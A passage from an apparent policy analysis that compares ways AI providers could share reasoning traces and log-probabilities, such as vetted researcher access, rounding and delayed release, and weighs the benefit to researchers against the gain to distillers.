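| Option | What users and researchers would regain | What a distiller would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Full traces for vetted researchers | Independent tests of monitoring and of summaries | Little, unless traces leak or a distiller passes the vetting |
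| Traces on screen only, in a web tool | Prompt debugging by hand | Thousands of traces a day with enough accounts |
| Log-probabilities rounded to one decimal place | Nearly all measures of confidence | Almost as much as from exact values |
| Log-probabilities of the top five tokens | Confidence, and tests with a few options | Part of the modest benefit of a longer list |
| Traces released after a year | Research on older models | Little where open models have caught up |

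Giving vetted researchers access would help safety research the most at the least risk. Limits on the number of traces would still matter, because even a small set can be valuable for training. The provider would also have to check people and institutions rather than accounts, which are easy to fake. This option would not help a customer whose agent fails.

Google showed traces only on screen in AI Studio until May 2025. This restriction slows down a distiller, who has to copy text from a web page, but it doesn't stop an organised campaign. If 1,000 accounts each viewed ten traces a day, a distiller could collect 10,000 in one day, as many examples as Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov used to train each student model.

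Rounding log-probabilities does little against distillation. Rounded to one decimal place, the log-probabilities of the five tokens in the cat example are −0.4, −1.4, −2.4, −3.4 and −5.4. Each implied probability is within about 5% of the true one, and the tokens stay in the same order, which is all that Han, Wu and Huang's method needs. Rounding is more useful against attacks that recover the output layer, because those depend on precise values. It also means that a customer watching for unannounced changes to the model would have to compare more prompts, since a small shift often leaves the rounded value the same.

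Returning a shorter list of log-probabilities would hinder a distiller more than rounding them would, but log-probabilities add little to full written replies. By the previous section's estimate, a distiller without any log-probabilities would need 1 to 3.5 times as many queries, so returning five would reduce the number of queries by at most a factor of 3.5. An email classifier with two labels needs only two log-probabilities.

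Delaying the release of traces protects a provider more when open models catch up quickly. DeepSeek released R1, with readable traces, four months after OpenAI announced o1-preview, so releasing o1-preview's traces after a year would have given distillers little new mathematical reasoning to train on. Traces about cyberattacks or dangerous biology could remain harmful for much longer, so the provider would have to leave those out. It could also protect customers' data by releasing only traces from test questions it had written itself.
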